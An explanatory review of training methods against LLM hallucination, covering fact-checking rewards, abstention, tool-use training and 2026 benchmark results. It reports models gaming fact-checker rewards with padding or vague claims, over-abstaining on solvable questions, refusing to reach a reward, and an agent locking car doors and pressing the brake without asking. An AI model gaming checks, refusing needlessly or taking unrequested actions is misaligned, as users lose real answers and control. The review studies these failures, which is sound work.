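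Any reward that penalises a single error also favours short answers. If each claim has an independent 10% chance of contradicting the evidence, an answer with 30 claims passes Binary RAR's check 4% of the time, and one with 10 claims passes 35% of the time. Under Binary RAR, the number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies fell from an average of 30.0 to 13.6. However, the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly dropped errors.

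Wang and colleagues' results are less encouraging. Their reward for a long answer was 1 only if a reference text supported every claim, with deductions for garbled or thin answers. They report the number of claims per answer and the share that were correct, which together give these averages for Qwen3-4B:

| | True claims per answer | False claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FActScore) | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
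| Open questions (LongFact) | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| Questions about a supplied text (FACTS Grounding) | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |

On biographies, where most of the model's claims had been false, training removed about ten false claims and added one true one. On LongFact, where the model was already 90% accurate, the model lost three true claims for every false one that training removed. Most readers would welcome the change on biographies, but many would object to losing so many true claims on LongFact.

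Two features of the training may explain why the model lost more detail than in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Wang and colleagues used no KL penalty, so training could move the model further from its original level of detail. Their reward also treated a true claim as an error if the reference text didn't mention it. When they rewarded the model for making more claims, its answers became longer but less accurate.

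Refusals account for another part of the gain. The share of Qwen3-4B's biographies with no false claims rose from 5% to 44%, but an answer that makes no claims counts as fully correct. Wang and colleagues read the answers and found that the model had refused about 30% of the requests.

The opposite problem is a model that abstains only when instructed to. Wang and colleagues trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question has no answer. When they left the instruction out of the test prompts, the model no longer refused any unanswerable questions. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt. Chen and colleagues' results for short questions also come from prompts that invited the model to abstain, so they may overstate how often it would abstain in ordinary use.

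Supervised training can make a model abstain far more often than these rewards do. Wei and colleagues tested R-Tuning, which trains a model by imitation to say "I don't know" to questions it failed. After this training on CRAG, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91% of school maths problems, although it had solved 83% of them before the training. The TruthRL model abstained on 3% and solved 85%.

### How models exploit the checker

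Models can exploit a fact-checker just as they can exploit a reward model. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with VeriScore as the reward, the model learned to add true but irrelevant facts and to replace details with general statements that were trivially correct. They stopped the run after 1,000 steps, half the usual number, to limit the damage to the model's other abilities.

They also tried variants of the reward to see what made Binary RAR more robust. Converting VeriScore to 0 or 1 did not solve the problem. Neither did rewarding the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict, because the model padded its answers with correct but less relevant statements. When the checker gave a rating from 0 to 10, the model learned to write in a style that the checker rated highly. Judging the whole answer with no partial credit worked best.

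In one test of Binary RAR, a KL penalty of β = 0.001 was too weak to stop the model from earning its reward with brief, uninformative answers, but β = 0.003 prevented this. The main experiments used 0.003 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.001 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

It is less clear that a 0-or-1 reward is better in general. Wang and colleagues compared a 0-or-1 reward with one equal to the share of supported claims and found little difference, though the continuous reward led to slightly more accurate individual claims. In that comparison, they did not test overall answer quality, where Chen and colleagues saw the most damage.

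A poor checker can also ruin training even when the model doesn't exploit it. When Wei and colleagues replaced their AI checker with a rule-based one, the TruthRL model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got none right. A rule-based checker can mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording, and if this happens often enough, the model earns more reward by abstaining than by answering.

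### Results on larger models

Most of these experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Wei and colleagues went up to 70 billion, and their results on CRAG show how the effect changes with size:

| | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.1% → 21.5% | 47.0% → 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.4% → 16.2% | 45.1% → 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.4% → 17.3% | 49.0% → 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% → 19.4% | 48.8% → 56.6% |
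| Qwen2.5 32B | 27.1% → 18.2% | 56.2% → 58.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.4% → 17.3% | 58.5% → 57.9% |

After training, all six models gave wrong answers to between 16% and 22% of questions. The larger models improved less because they made fewer errors to begin with. On average across the four question sets, TruthRL reduced wrong answers from 28.6% to 21.0% for the 70-billion-parameter model and from 54.1% to 18.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

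Chaduvula and colleagues found the opposite trend with F-DPO and concluded that larger models benefit more. F-DPO reduced the hallucination rate of their largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, from 0.072 to 0.008 on their own test set, but only from 0.009 to 0.008 on AlpacaEval. TruthRL is more informative about scale because it covers larger models and reports right and wrong answers separately.

The method would probably still help a leading assistant, but by much less than the headline figures for small models. The gain would also depend on how much similar training the assistant had already received. On the same four question sets, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave 28% wrong answers and 65% right ones, while the trained 70-billion-parameter model gave 21% wrong and 51% right. The trained model made fewer errors only because it left many more questions unanswered.

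## How tool use is trained and what the training changes

Developers now train tool use mainly with outcome rewards, which are based on checks of a model's calls or the result of its task. Human preferences played a larger part in the first well-known experiment. Outcome rewards have made small models much better at tasks that take several calls, but in some experiments they have also made models far more likely to call tools that don't exist.

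### Early experiments

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) taught GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only web browser. At each step the model received the question and the text of the current page, and replied with a command, such as to search Bing, click a link or quote from the page. The software saved the quotations as references, and the model wrote its answer from them at the end.

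GPT-3 had not learned the format of the commands, so OpenAI first trained it to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. People also made about 21,500 comparisons between answers, and most of these went into training a reward model. The researchers used the reward model in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, in which PPO adjusted the model towards higher scores. The other was "best-of-64", in which the imitation model answered each question 64 times and the researchers kept the answer with the highest score, with no further training.

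People preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the imitation model 68% of the time, and the reinforcement learning answers 58% of the time. Combining the two methods added little. Nakano and colleagues suggest that best-of-64 did better partly because it could visit many more websites and then judge what it had found. They also found that tuning the imitation model more carefully closed much of its original gap with reinforcement learning. The basic skill of browsing therefore came from imitation, and training on preferences added a modest improvement. People compared finished answers, so their preferences affected the search commands only indirectly.

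References made judging easier, but they also gave the model an incentive to choose sources that judges would find convincing, even if those sources didn't reflect the evidence fairly. When asked whether a wish made in a dream will succeed, WebGPT answered that the power of thought can make wishes come true. Nakano and colleagues didn't measure hallucination directly in the long answers because the judges found subtle hallucinations hard to spot.

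Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, used no preference data. They had GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, insert possible tool calls into ordinary web text. They ran the calls and kept those whose results helped the model predict the next words. The rule was

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

L⁺ is the model's prediction loss on the words after the call when it is given the call and its result. L⁻ is its loss on the same words with no call, or with the call but no result, whichever is lower. The threshold τ sets how far L⁺ must fall below L⁻.

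In one example sentence, 400 of 1,400 participants pass a test, and a calculator call placed just before the figure "29%" returns 0.29. The first token after the call has a weight of one third in the loss, and later tokens have smaller weights. If the result raises the probability of "29" from 1% to 90%, the loss falls by log(90)/3, or 1.5, which is enough to pass a threshold of 1.

Schick and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the surviving calls. On three sets of short statements with a missing fact, the fine-tuned model beat the best comparable version without tools by 5 to 19 percentage points. It called a question-answering tool in 98% of cases, partly because the software was set to start a call whenever the marker for one was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, even if another token was more likely.

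*Llama 2* (Meta, 2023) claims that tool use can emerge from alignment training (SFT and RLHF) without any examples of tool use, but the evidence is weak. The paper shows one conversation in which Llama 2-Chat used several tools in sequence. It also reports that the model, when given a calculator, scored 67%, 69% and 82% on three sets of maths problems, compared with 40%, 29% and 44% for Toolformer.

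Meta took the Toolformer scores from the earlier paper, and Toolformer was built on a different base model. Meta reported no scores for the pretrained Llama 2, the SFT version, or the chat model without a calculator. The test therefore can't show that RLHF helped, or even that the calculator did. At most, Meta's evidence suggests that a chat model can use unfamiliar tools from their descriptions.

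A model can write valid tool calls without benefiting from them. *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3 chat models could call tools when prompted, without training on tool-use data. But a Llama 3 model did worse on its tasks when it was allowed to use tools.

### Rewards for calls and results

A typical training step with reinforcement learning now works like this:

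1. The model attempts a task with its tools, often reasoning before each call, until it gives a final reply.
2. It repeats the task several times, producing several different sequences of calls.
3. A program scores each sequence.
4. GRPO updates the model from these scores. It skips the text that the tools returned, because the model didn't write it.

The score in step 3 can come from the calls themselves. *ToolRL* (2025) gives 1 point if the output has the required parts in the right order, and between −3 and 3 points for how well the calls match a reference. *ToolSample* (2025) describes a reward of this kind that gives credit for the tool's name, argument names and argument values, then rescales the total.

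Suppose the correct call is `get_forecast(city="Lyon", date="tomorrow")`. The name is worth 1 point, the argument names 1 and the values 2, and the program rescales the total from 0–4 to the range from −3 to 3. If every call is in the right format, the rewards are:

| Model's call | Points for the call | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| `get_forecast(city="Lyon", date="tomorrow")` | 4 | 4 |
| `get_forecast(city="Lyon", date="today")` | 3 | 2.5 |
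| `find_hotels(city="Lyon", date="tomorrow")`, arguments count anyway | 3 | 2.5 |
| The same call, arguments count only if the tool is right | 0 | −2 |

If a reward scores arguments even when the model calls the wrong tool, a model asked for a weather forecast can earn as much by searching for a hotel as by getting the forecast for the wrong day. *MATCH* (2026) calls this "credit leakage" and, like ToolSample, scores arguments only when the tool's name is correct. It still gives partial credit, because an all-or-nothing reward gives the model little to learn from when most attempts fail.

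Other methods score only the result of the task, which leaves the model free to find its own sequence of calls.

Neither kind of score is preference feedback. AI models often help prepare the training data, but this isn't RLAIF unless an AI also judges the answers. Preferences can still be useful when there is no reference for what the model should do. *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, treats efficient tool use as an alignment problem and argues that earlier work had largely overlooked how tool use relates to what a model already knows.

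### More completed tasks, more invented tools

Yin and colleagues tested how a reward based only on the outcome affects tool hallucination. They replicated ReCall, a method that trains a model to alternate between reasoning and tool calls, on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks came from SynTool, a synthetic dataset in which each request requires a combination of the supplied tools.

As training went on, the model did better on SynTool and worse on SimpleToolHalluBench, where the right tool is always missing:

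| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| SynTool reward | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Multi-turn tool use (BFCL) | 13.6% | 23.5% |
| Hallucination with no tools | 34.8% | 90.2% |
| Hallucination with only an irrelevant tool | 54.7% | 100% |
| Following simple instructions (IFEval) | 62.4% | 59.8% |
| Following complex instructions (ComplexBench) | 60.8% | 59.4% |

The model followed instructions almost as well as before, so a general decline in instruction following doesn't explain the change. A developer who measured only task reward and BFCL would have seen both improve.

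The training tasks probably explain part of the increase. SynTool always supplies the tools that a request needs, so the model never earns a reward for declining to call one. But Yin and colleagues also trained the model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that involve no tools, and both hallucination rates still rose. They suspect that the reasoning itself is largely responsible.

To test this, they repeated the SynTool training without requiring the model to reason before calling a tool. The rates rose only to 41.4% with no tools and 63.6% with an irrelevant one. However, this version also learned much less, as its reward rose by 0.06, compared with 0.23 for the version required to reason.

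For each 0.01 of reward gained, the hallucination rate with no tools rose by 1.1 percentage points in the version without reasoning and by 2.4 points in the version with it. Reasoning may well have an effect of its own, but this comparison assumes that hallucination rises in proportion to reward, which may not necessarily be true. A fairer test would compare the version without reasoning with an earlier checkpoint of the reasoning version that had reached the same reward.

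Yin and colleagues also compared eight pairs of released models or settings, and the reasoning version hallucinated more in every pair. The best-controlled comparisons use Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, because users can switch their "thinking" mode on and off without changing the model. With an irrelevant tool, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate from 36.2% to 56.8%. With no tools, the rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.4%, or about four more responses out of 296. For the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, the rate with no tools was 1.0% for the standard version and 4.4% for the reasoning version. Most of the eight increases were far smaller than those in the ReCall experiment.

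The evidence for a mechanism inside the model was less conclusive. The maths training changed the model's internal activations little on maths problems but much more on requests for tools. Yin and colleagues suggest that reasoning training disrupts how the model represents tools. But the SynTool training shifted activations by similar amounts on both kinds of input, and hallucination still rose sharply, so a selective disruption of tool representations doesn't explain the main result.

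They then tried two remedies on the ReCall model:

| | Hallucination with no tools | Hallucination with an irrelevant tool | SynTool reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCall model | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| With an instruction not to use unlisted tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| After DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The DPO data consisted of preference pairs for two situations. If the tool was missing, the preferred answer admitted this and the rejected one made up a result. If the tool was available, the preferred answer used it and the rejected one refused. Although the second kind of pair favored tool use, DPO removed nearly half of the reward the model had gained from ReCall. The model also still hallucinated more than before any of this training.

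Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility". Two remedies on one small model can't establish that.

### Training on cases where a call would be wrong

Lu and colleagues changed the training tasks as well as the reward. They noticed that existing datasets rarely teach models to hold off on calling a tool. In the data they used for ToolRL, about 87% of the examples require an immediate call. They also tested Qwen3-8B on requests that left out necessary information. The model identified the gap in its reasoning in 95% of responses but asked the user for the information in only 65%.

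Their method, StateAlign, starts with recorded conversations that contain tool calls. A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, filters out poor examples and rewrites others to change one condition. There are five kinds of training state, shown here for a customer who wants the details of an order:

| Situation | Right action | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|
| The customer gives the order number | Look up the order | 58.7% |
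| The customer gives no order number | Ask for it | 13.1% |
| The customer describes a blue desk bought on March 3, and a search tool can find the number | Search for the number first | 9.9% |
| No available tool can look up orders | Decline | 6.5% |
| The details are already in the conversation | Reply without another call | 11.8% |

This produced about 30,000 examples. Lu and colleagues linked 55% of them to a counterpart that differs in one condition and requires a different action.

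The outcome reward covers a short interaction rather than a single call. If the model makes the correct call on step k, it earns

0.8^(k−1) × (0.5 if it made unnecessary calls, otherwise 1)

If the model asks for the order number and then looks up the order on the second step, it receives a reward of 0.8. An unnecessary call reduces the reward to 0.4. If the model tries to look up the order before it has the number, the interaction ends with a reward of 0. If the recorded conversation continues, the model must also take the right next step to receive any reward.

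StateAlign adds a second training signal, which compares how well each token fits the current situation and its counterpart:

token score = log π₀(token | current state) − log π₀(token | paired state)

π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, which also sees an outline of the right steps for each state. The program limits the score to between −1 and 1. Suppose the current request lacks an order number and the paired one includes it. If π₀ gives the next token a probability of 30% in the current state and 15% in the other, the score is log 2, or 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. A token that assumes the number is known would tend to get a negative score.

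These scores come from the model's own probabilities, not from a preference judgement or the outcome of the task. They still provide a training signal when every attempt earns the same reward and GRPO's advantages are all zero.

Lu and colleagues also tested the parts separately on Qwen3-8B. The simplest version rewards only the next step, giving 1 for a correct action and 0 otherwise.

| | Multi-turn accuracy (BFCL) | Hallucination with no tools | Hallucination with an irrelevant tool |
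|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.5% | 59.8% | 28.2% |
| Single-step reward, original data | 47.2% | 63.3% | 37.2% |
| Single-step reward, constructed states | 51.9% | 55.6% | 26.6% |
| Interaction reward, constructed states | 53.0% | 62.2% | 30.3% |
| StateAlign (adds token scores) | 55.2% | 56.1% | 25.0% |

The effect of outcome training depended heavily on the choice of examples. Ordinary outcome training on the original data raised both hallucination rates, as Yin and colleagues had found, but the same kind of reward lowered them and improved accuracy more when training used the constructed states.

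The effect of the token scores is harder to assess. Lu and colleagues emphasise that the scores reduced hallucination with no tools from 62.2% to 56.1%. But the untrained model's rate was 59.8%, so training lowered it by only 3.7 percentage points, and training on the same data with the single-step reward lowered it just as much. StateAlign also had the highest multi-turn accuracy, but the error margins for accuracy come from repeated tests of the same trained model, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

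Lu and colleagues used StateAlign to train five models with 4 billion to 14 billion parameters. All five improved in multi-turn accuracy and hallucinated less when no tools were available, but the size of the reduction varied widely. The no-tool hallucination rate fell from 72.6% to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 53.9% to 45.0% for Qwen3-14B, whose rate with an irrelevant tool rose slightly, from 20.7% to 22.6%. Better tool use and less hallucination can therefore go together, contrary to what Yin and colleagues concluded, although the trained Qwen3-8B still hallucinated in more than half of the no-tool cases.

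The training also made models more persistent after a tool error. In one test, a call to start a car failed because the doors weren't locked. The original Qwen3-8B reported the problem and asked whether to lock them. The StateAlign version locked the doors and tried again. After a second error, because the brake pedal wasn't pressed, it pressed the pedal and started the engine. BFCL counts this as a success, but some users may prefer an agent that asks before taking extra actions.

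### Whether to call a tool at all

Most of these experiments use a reference to determine when a call is right, but a deployed assistant often has to decide whether a search is worthwhile when it could answer from memory. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, split this decision into three questions: whether the model needs help, whether the tool would improve its answer, and whether the improvement would justify the cost.

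They asked seven models to write a paragraph about each of 500 people, products and other subjects taken from real ChatGPT conversations. Each model did this without web search, with a compulsory search, and with a free choice. GPT-4o then checked the claims in each paragraph against the web. These are the average shares of correct claims for four of the models, with the share of questions on which they searched in brackets:

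| | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

Mistral's model never searched, although searching would have helped it a lot. Llama 3.2 searched every time, even when it didn't need to. Requiring GPT-5.5 to search barely improved its average performance, because losses on some questions offset gains on others.

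Requiring GPT-OSS-120B to search improved 154 of the 350 answers that had room for improvement, but made 48 of the other 150 worse. For example, the model described the colour "Sky Blue" without error from memory, but scored lower after a search.

The last column of the table overstates what a better decision rule could achieve, because it uses the higher of two scores for each question. Both scores vary by chance, partly because the AI judge makes mistakes, so always picking the higher one would make even a useless search tool appear to help.

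Tool calls can do much more harm when a model uses the tool badly. On arithmetic word problems with large numbers, Llama 3.2 called a calculator 97% of the time and solved 2% of the problems. When Wu and colleagues let it use the calculator on only 20% of the problems, it solved 14%.

An assistant can weigh a call by comparing its expected benefit with its cost. Let p be the chance of a correct answer from memory and q the chance after a search. A correct answer is worth V to the user, a wrong one costs L, and the search costs c in money and waiting time. If the assistant is going to answer either way, the net gain from searching is

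(q − p) × (V + L) − c

Suppose someone asks when a pharmacy closes. A correct answer is worth $1, a wrong one costs $3 because of a wasted trip, and a search costs 5 cents, mostly in waiting time. If the assistant has a 60% chance of being right from memory and a 90% chance after a search, searching gains 0.3 × $4 − $0.05, or $1.15, since a correct answer is worth $4 more than a wrong one. If the question is about the capital of Australia, the chance might be 99% from memory and 98% after a search, because a page could mislead the model. With the same payoffs, searching would lose 9 cents.

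The assistant can also say that it doesn't know, which is worth $0. When an error costs three times what a correct answer is worth, a 60% chance of being right is too low to justify answering from memory, as it is under Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, so without a search the assistant should abstain. Searching and then answering is worth $0.55. The search is still worthwhile, but its value should be measured by the $0.55 it adds over abstaining rather than the $1.15 it adds over answering from memory.

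A model can make this choice well only if it can estimate p and q. An overconfident model that estimates a 90% chance of getting the closing time right without searching will skip the search and give an answer that is wrong 40% of the time. Training that damages calibration could also lead to too few searches. Wu and colleagues didn't test this because they compared finished models rather than stages of training.

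They did find that a model's internal activations contain useful information about p. They trained a small classifier on these activations to predict when a model needed help, and used it to decide when to search. With GPT-OSS-120B, this raised the score from 0.72 to 0.76. The model also scored 0.76 when it had to search for every question, but with the classifier it searched for only 72% of them.

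Predicting q was much harder, because it depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it. Similar classifiers for whether a call would help were unreliable. Need alone can also be a poor guide to when to call a tool. When the need classifier controlled when Mistral's model used a calculator, calls rose from 5% to 43% of the word problems, but the share of problems the model solved fell from 51% to 43%.

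The software around a model also affects its use of tools. In many systems, a search program selects which tools the model will see. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed list of five tools with lists that varied in length with the request and were usually shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right tool 87.1% of the time with the fixed list and 93.1% of the time with the variable ones, without any further training.

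## Hallucination rates of deployed assistants, with and without web search

In late 2026, the leading assistants differ much more in how often they guess than in their factual knowledge. On AA-Omniscience, which tests models on short factual questions without tools, Google's Gemini 4 Argon gives a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it fails to answer correctly. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is 59%, but Astra answers many more questions correctly.

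### Answers from memory

These results are from version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, with each model's reasoning effort in brackets. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | about 65% to 77% | 59% | about 14% to 21% |
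| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2% |

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Fable 5.2 got about 12% of the questions wrong and had a net score (right minus wrong) of 67.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Opus 5.5's hallucination rate as 50% and its net score as 48, but doesn't give its accuracy. If the accuracy is a%, then a − 0.5 × (100 − a) = 48, so a is about 65. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives Astra's hallucination rate and ranks only Fable 5.2 above it for accuracy. Astra's accuracy is therefore higher than Opus 5.5's and at most 77%, the lowest of the three Fable 5.2 scores at the top of the leaderboard.

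The best model for a user depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gets 21 more right than Carbon and about 7 more wrong. Fable 5.2 is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than roughly three times as much harm as a right answer does good. Fable 5.2 is probably better for settling a bet, and Carbon for checking a drug dose.

LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, at 8%. It rarely gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one, but a model of that size probably doesn't know most of the answers.

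Reports about Gemini 4 Carbon conflict because its hallucination rate depends on the effort setting. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) calls it the frontier model least likely to hallucinate in its headline. That was wrong at high effort, because Carbon's rate was 11% and Argon's was 4%. The current leaderboard ranks Carbon first, but at medium effort, where its rate is also 4%.

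So the same model's rate nearly triples when it reasons for longer. This may be because it then answers questions it would otherwise have abstained on, and gets some of them wrong. The table compares Google's models at "high" with the others at "max", so some of the gap between developers may come from the settings.

The version of the test also matters. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15% for Argon on the older version. A month later, Argon had an accuracy of 48% and a hallucination rate of 4% on version 1.1. Between the two results, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were public or had become too easy, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or faulty.

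Corrections to the reference answers may explain part of the fall in Argon's rate. When a reference answer is wrong, the grader marks a correct answer as a hallucination, and such cases make up a large share of the errors of a model that rarely guesses. GPT-6 Astra, which guesses often, had a rate of 51% on the old version and 50% on the new one. Removing easy questions can't explain the fall in Argon's rate, because the rate counts only the questions that a model doesn't get right.

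According to its methodology page, Artificial Analysis asks each of the 3,000 questions in version 1.1 once. Chance could therefore move GPT-6.2 Astra's rate by about 3 percentage points either way and Carbon's by about 2, far less than the gap between them. Memorised questions don't seem to have affected scores much, since scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

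GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% is also higher than its predecessor GPT-6 Astra's 50% on the same version of the test, but the newer model doesn't necessarily give more wrong answers. If accuracy had risen from 62% to 70%, for example, wrong answers would have fallen from 19% of all questions to 18%.

### OpenAI's tests on ChatGPT conversations

AA-Omniscience uses difficult questions, so it doesn't measure how often an assistant misleads people in everyday use. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 came closer by using prompts representative of ChatGPT's traffic. The models could browse the web, and an AI grader checked the claims in their answers. GPT-5's reasoning model made at least one major factual error in 4.8% of its answers, compared with 22% for o3, the earlier reasoning model.

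People who checked the same claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch errors that people had missed. Given that much disagreement, the models' exact error rates are less certain than the finding that GPT-5 makes far fewer errors than o3.

OpenAI also tested the models on open-ended prompts from LongFact and FActScore, with browsing on and off. GPT-5's reasoning model made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 in both settings.

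OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports results on conversations that users had flagged. These are not production error rates, because people mostly flag an answer when they notice something wrong with it. Suppose 5% of 100,000 answers contain an error, and users flag 4% of the answers with errors and 0.1% of the others. Of the 295 flagged answers, 200 (68%) would contain an error, compared with 5% of all answers.

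Comparisons between models on such a set can also mislead. Some of the original errors happened by chance, so even the same model would make fewer errors if it answered the flagged prompts again. Comparing a new model's answers with the original ones therefore makes the new model look better than it is. Running both models on the prompts again removes that advantage, but the prompts still over-represent the older model's weak points.

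Flagged conversations also leave out errors that users didn't notice. Wen and colleagues found that preference training can make wrong answers more convincing, so a model could make fewer errors that users flag but more that they miss. OpenAI's documentation doesn't help much with these questions. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) that the GPT-6 Astra card does not always properly explain its evaluations.

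### How search removes errors and adds new ones

A search can supply facts that the model never learned and a source that the reader can check, but it may also return a poor page, or the assistant may misread a good one. The chance of a correct answer after a search is

q = g × a + (1 − g) × b

Suppose a search returns a page with the right information 85% of the time. The model answers correctly 95% of the time when it has such a page, but only 30% of the time when it doesn't, because the pages it finds instead often mislead it. With search, it then answers correctly about 85% of the time (0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.30). A model that would have been right 60% of the time from memory gains 25 percentage points, but one that would have been right 90% of the time loses 5 points.

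This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that requiring a search helped GPT-OSS-120B much more than GPT-5.5, which made fewer errors when answering from memory. In the formula, a better search engine raises g without any training, while training can raise a and b by teaching the model to read pages carefully and doubt bad ones.

Careful reading matters most when an assistant has to support each claim with a source, as *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) requires. The test has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, for three turns in all. The follow-ups matter because an assistant may build on its own earlier mistake.

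The assistant must cite a source in the text for each factual claim. An AI judge then searches the web repeatedly, retrieves the full text of sources and checks whether they support the claims. The judge can therefore catch both invented sources and real ones that don't support the claim.

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. The rate with search was the lowest of any configuration. GPT-5.2 Thinking with search hallucinated in 38.2% of cases.

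Search roughly halved Opus 4.5's hallucination rate, but part of that improvement must come from more accurate citations rather than fewer false statements. Without search, the assistant has to recall its sources from memory, so a true statement can still be counted as a hallucination because it cites the wrong paper, whereas with search it can cite a page it has just opened.

A model can still get a lot wrong even when it can look things up, as the remaining 30% shows. For example, an assistant may find a medical guideline that recommends a drug for adults and cite it for a claim about children. The link works and the page is on the right subject, so a reader who only glances at it would probably accept the claim.

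HalluHard's rates are much higher than those in OpenAI's GPT-5 card, but the two tests measure different things. HalluHard uses difficult questions in specialist fields and requires support for each claim, while OpenAI used ordinary prompts and counted answers with major errors. Both models tested in HalluHard are also about a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Google's own factuality benchmark also suggests search helps. The article notes that a Google model leads the benchmark, which is a reason for caution, although Google keeps some questions private and accepts other developers' models.

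### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Web search can't help an assistant count how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them, or name the colour of the third letter of each word on a pictured neon sign. Both questions come from *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026. It has 544 text and image prompts that most people would find easy, grouped into 136 families of four closely related prompts.

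The main score, family pass^4, extends the pass^k measure from τ-bench. It measures how consistently a model is right across repeated attempts and across the related prompts in a family. Family pass@4 measures whether the model succeeds at least once.

The top five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, but they averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) names GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader, with 92.4%. The weakest of the 12 models that Kelly and colleagues chart scored 18.6% on family pass^4, though all 12 scored at least 98.5% on family pass@4.

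Even at 97% accuracy, the chance of four right answers in a row is 89% if errors are independent. A 3% error rate may be tolerable for a single question, but a business that runs thousands of such questions a day without human checks would get many wrong answers every day.

Astra leads Humanity's First Exam but has the highest hallucination rate in the AA-Omniscience table, so the two tests measure different abilities. Mistakes about images made up 73% of wrong answers on the exam, and more reasoning helped much less with these than with mistakes about text. Training a model to say "I don't know" about obscure facts wouldn't necessarily stop it from making false statements about an image, such as miscounting the mugs in it.

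The exam also doesn't estimate how often assistants fail on easy questions in general, because it over-represents the known weaknesses of earlier models, as OpenAI's flagged conversations do. Kelly and colleagues kept an opening prompt for a family only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got it wrong in four attempts. They also required that a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person.

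### How much of the improvement comes from feedback training

Newer assistants do guess less than those of early 2026. The older version of AA-Omniscience allows two comparisons between releases on the same test. The spring figures come from an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard:

| | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh), spring 2026 | 57% | about 37% | about 86% |
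| GPT-6 Astra (max), September 2026 | 63% | about 19% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, spring 2026 | 55% | about 22% | about 49% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high), September 2026 | 50% | about 8% | 15% |

Each fall in wrong answers comes partly from knowing more and partly from guessing less. GPT-6 Astra failed to answer 37% of the questions correctly. If it had guessed as readily as GPT-5.5, it would have given wrong answers to 86% of those, or 32% of all questions. Greater accuracy therefore accounts for about 5 points of the 18-percentage-point fall, and less guessing for the other 13.

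The whole improvement in Google's models came from guessing less. Argon answered fewer questions correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so at the same rate of guessing, its share of wrong answers would have been 2 or 3 percentage points higher. It was about 14 points lower. Pretraining on more facts is therefore unlikely to have been the main cause.

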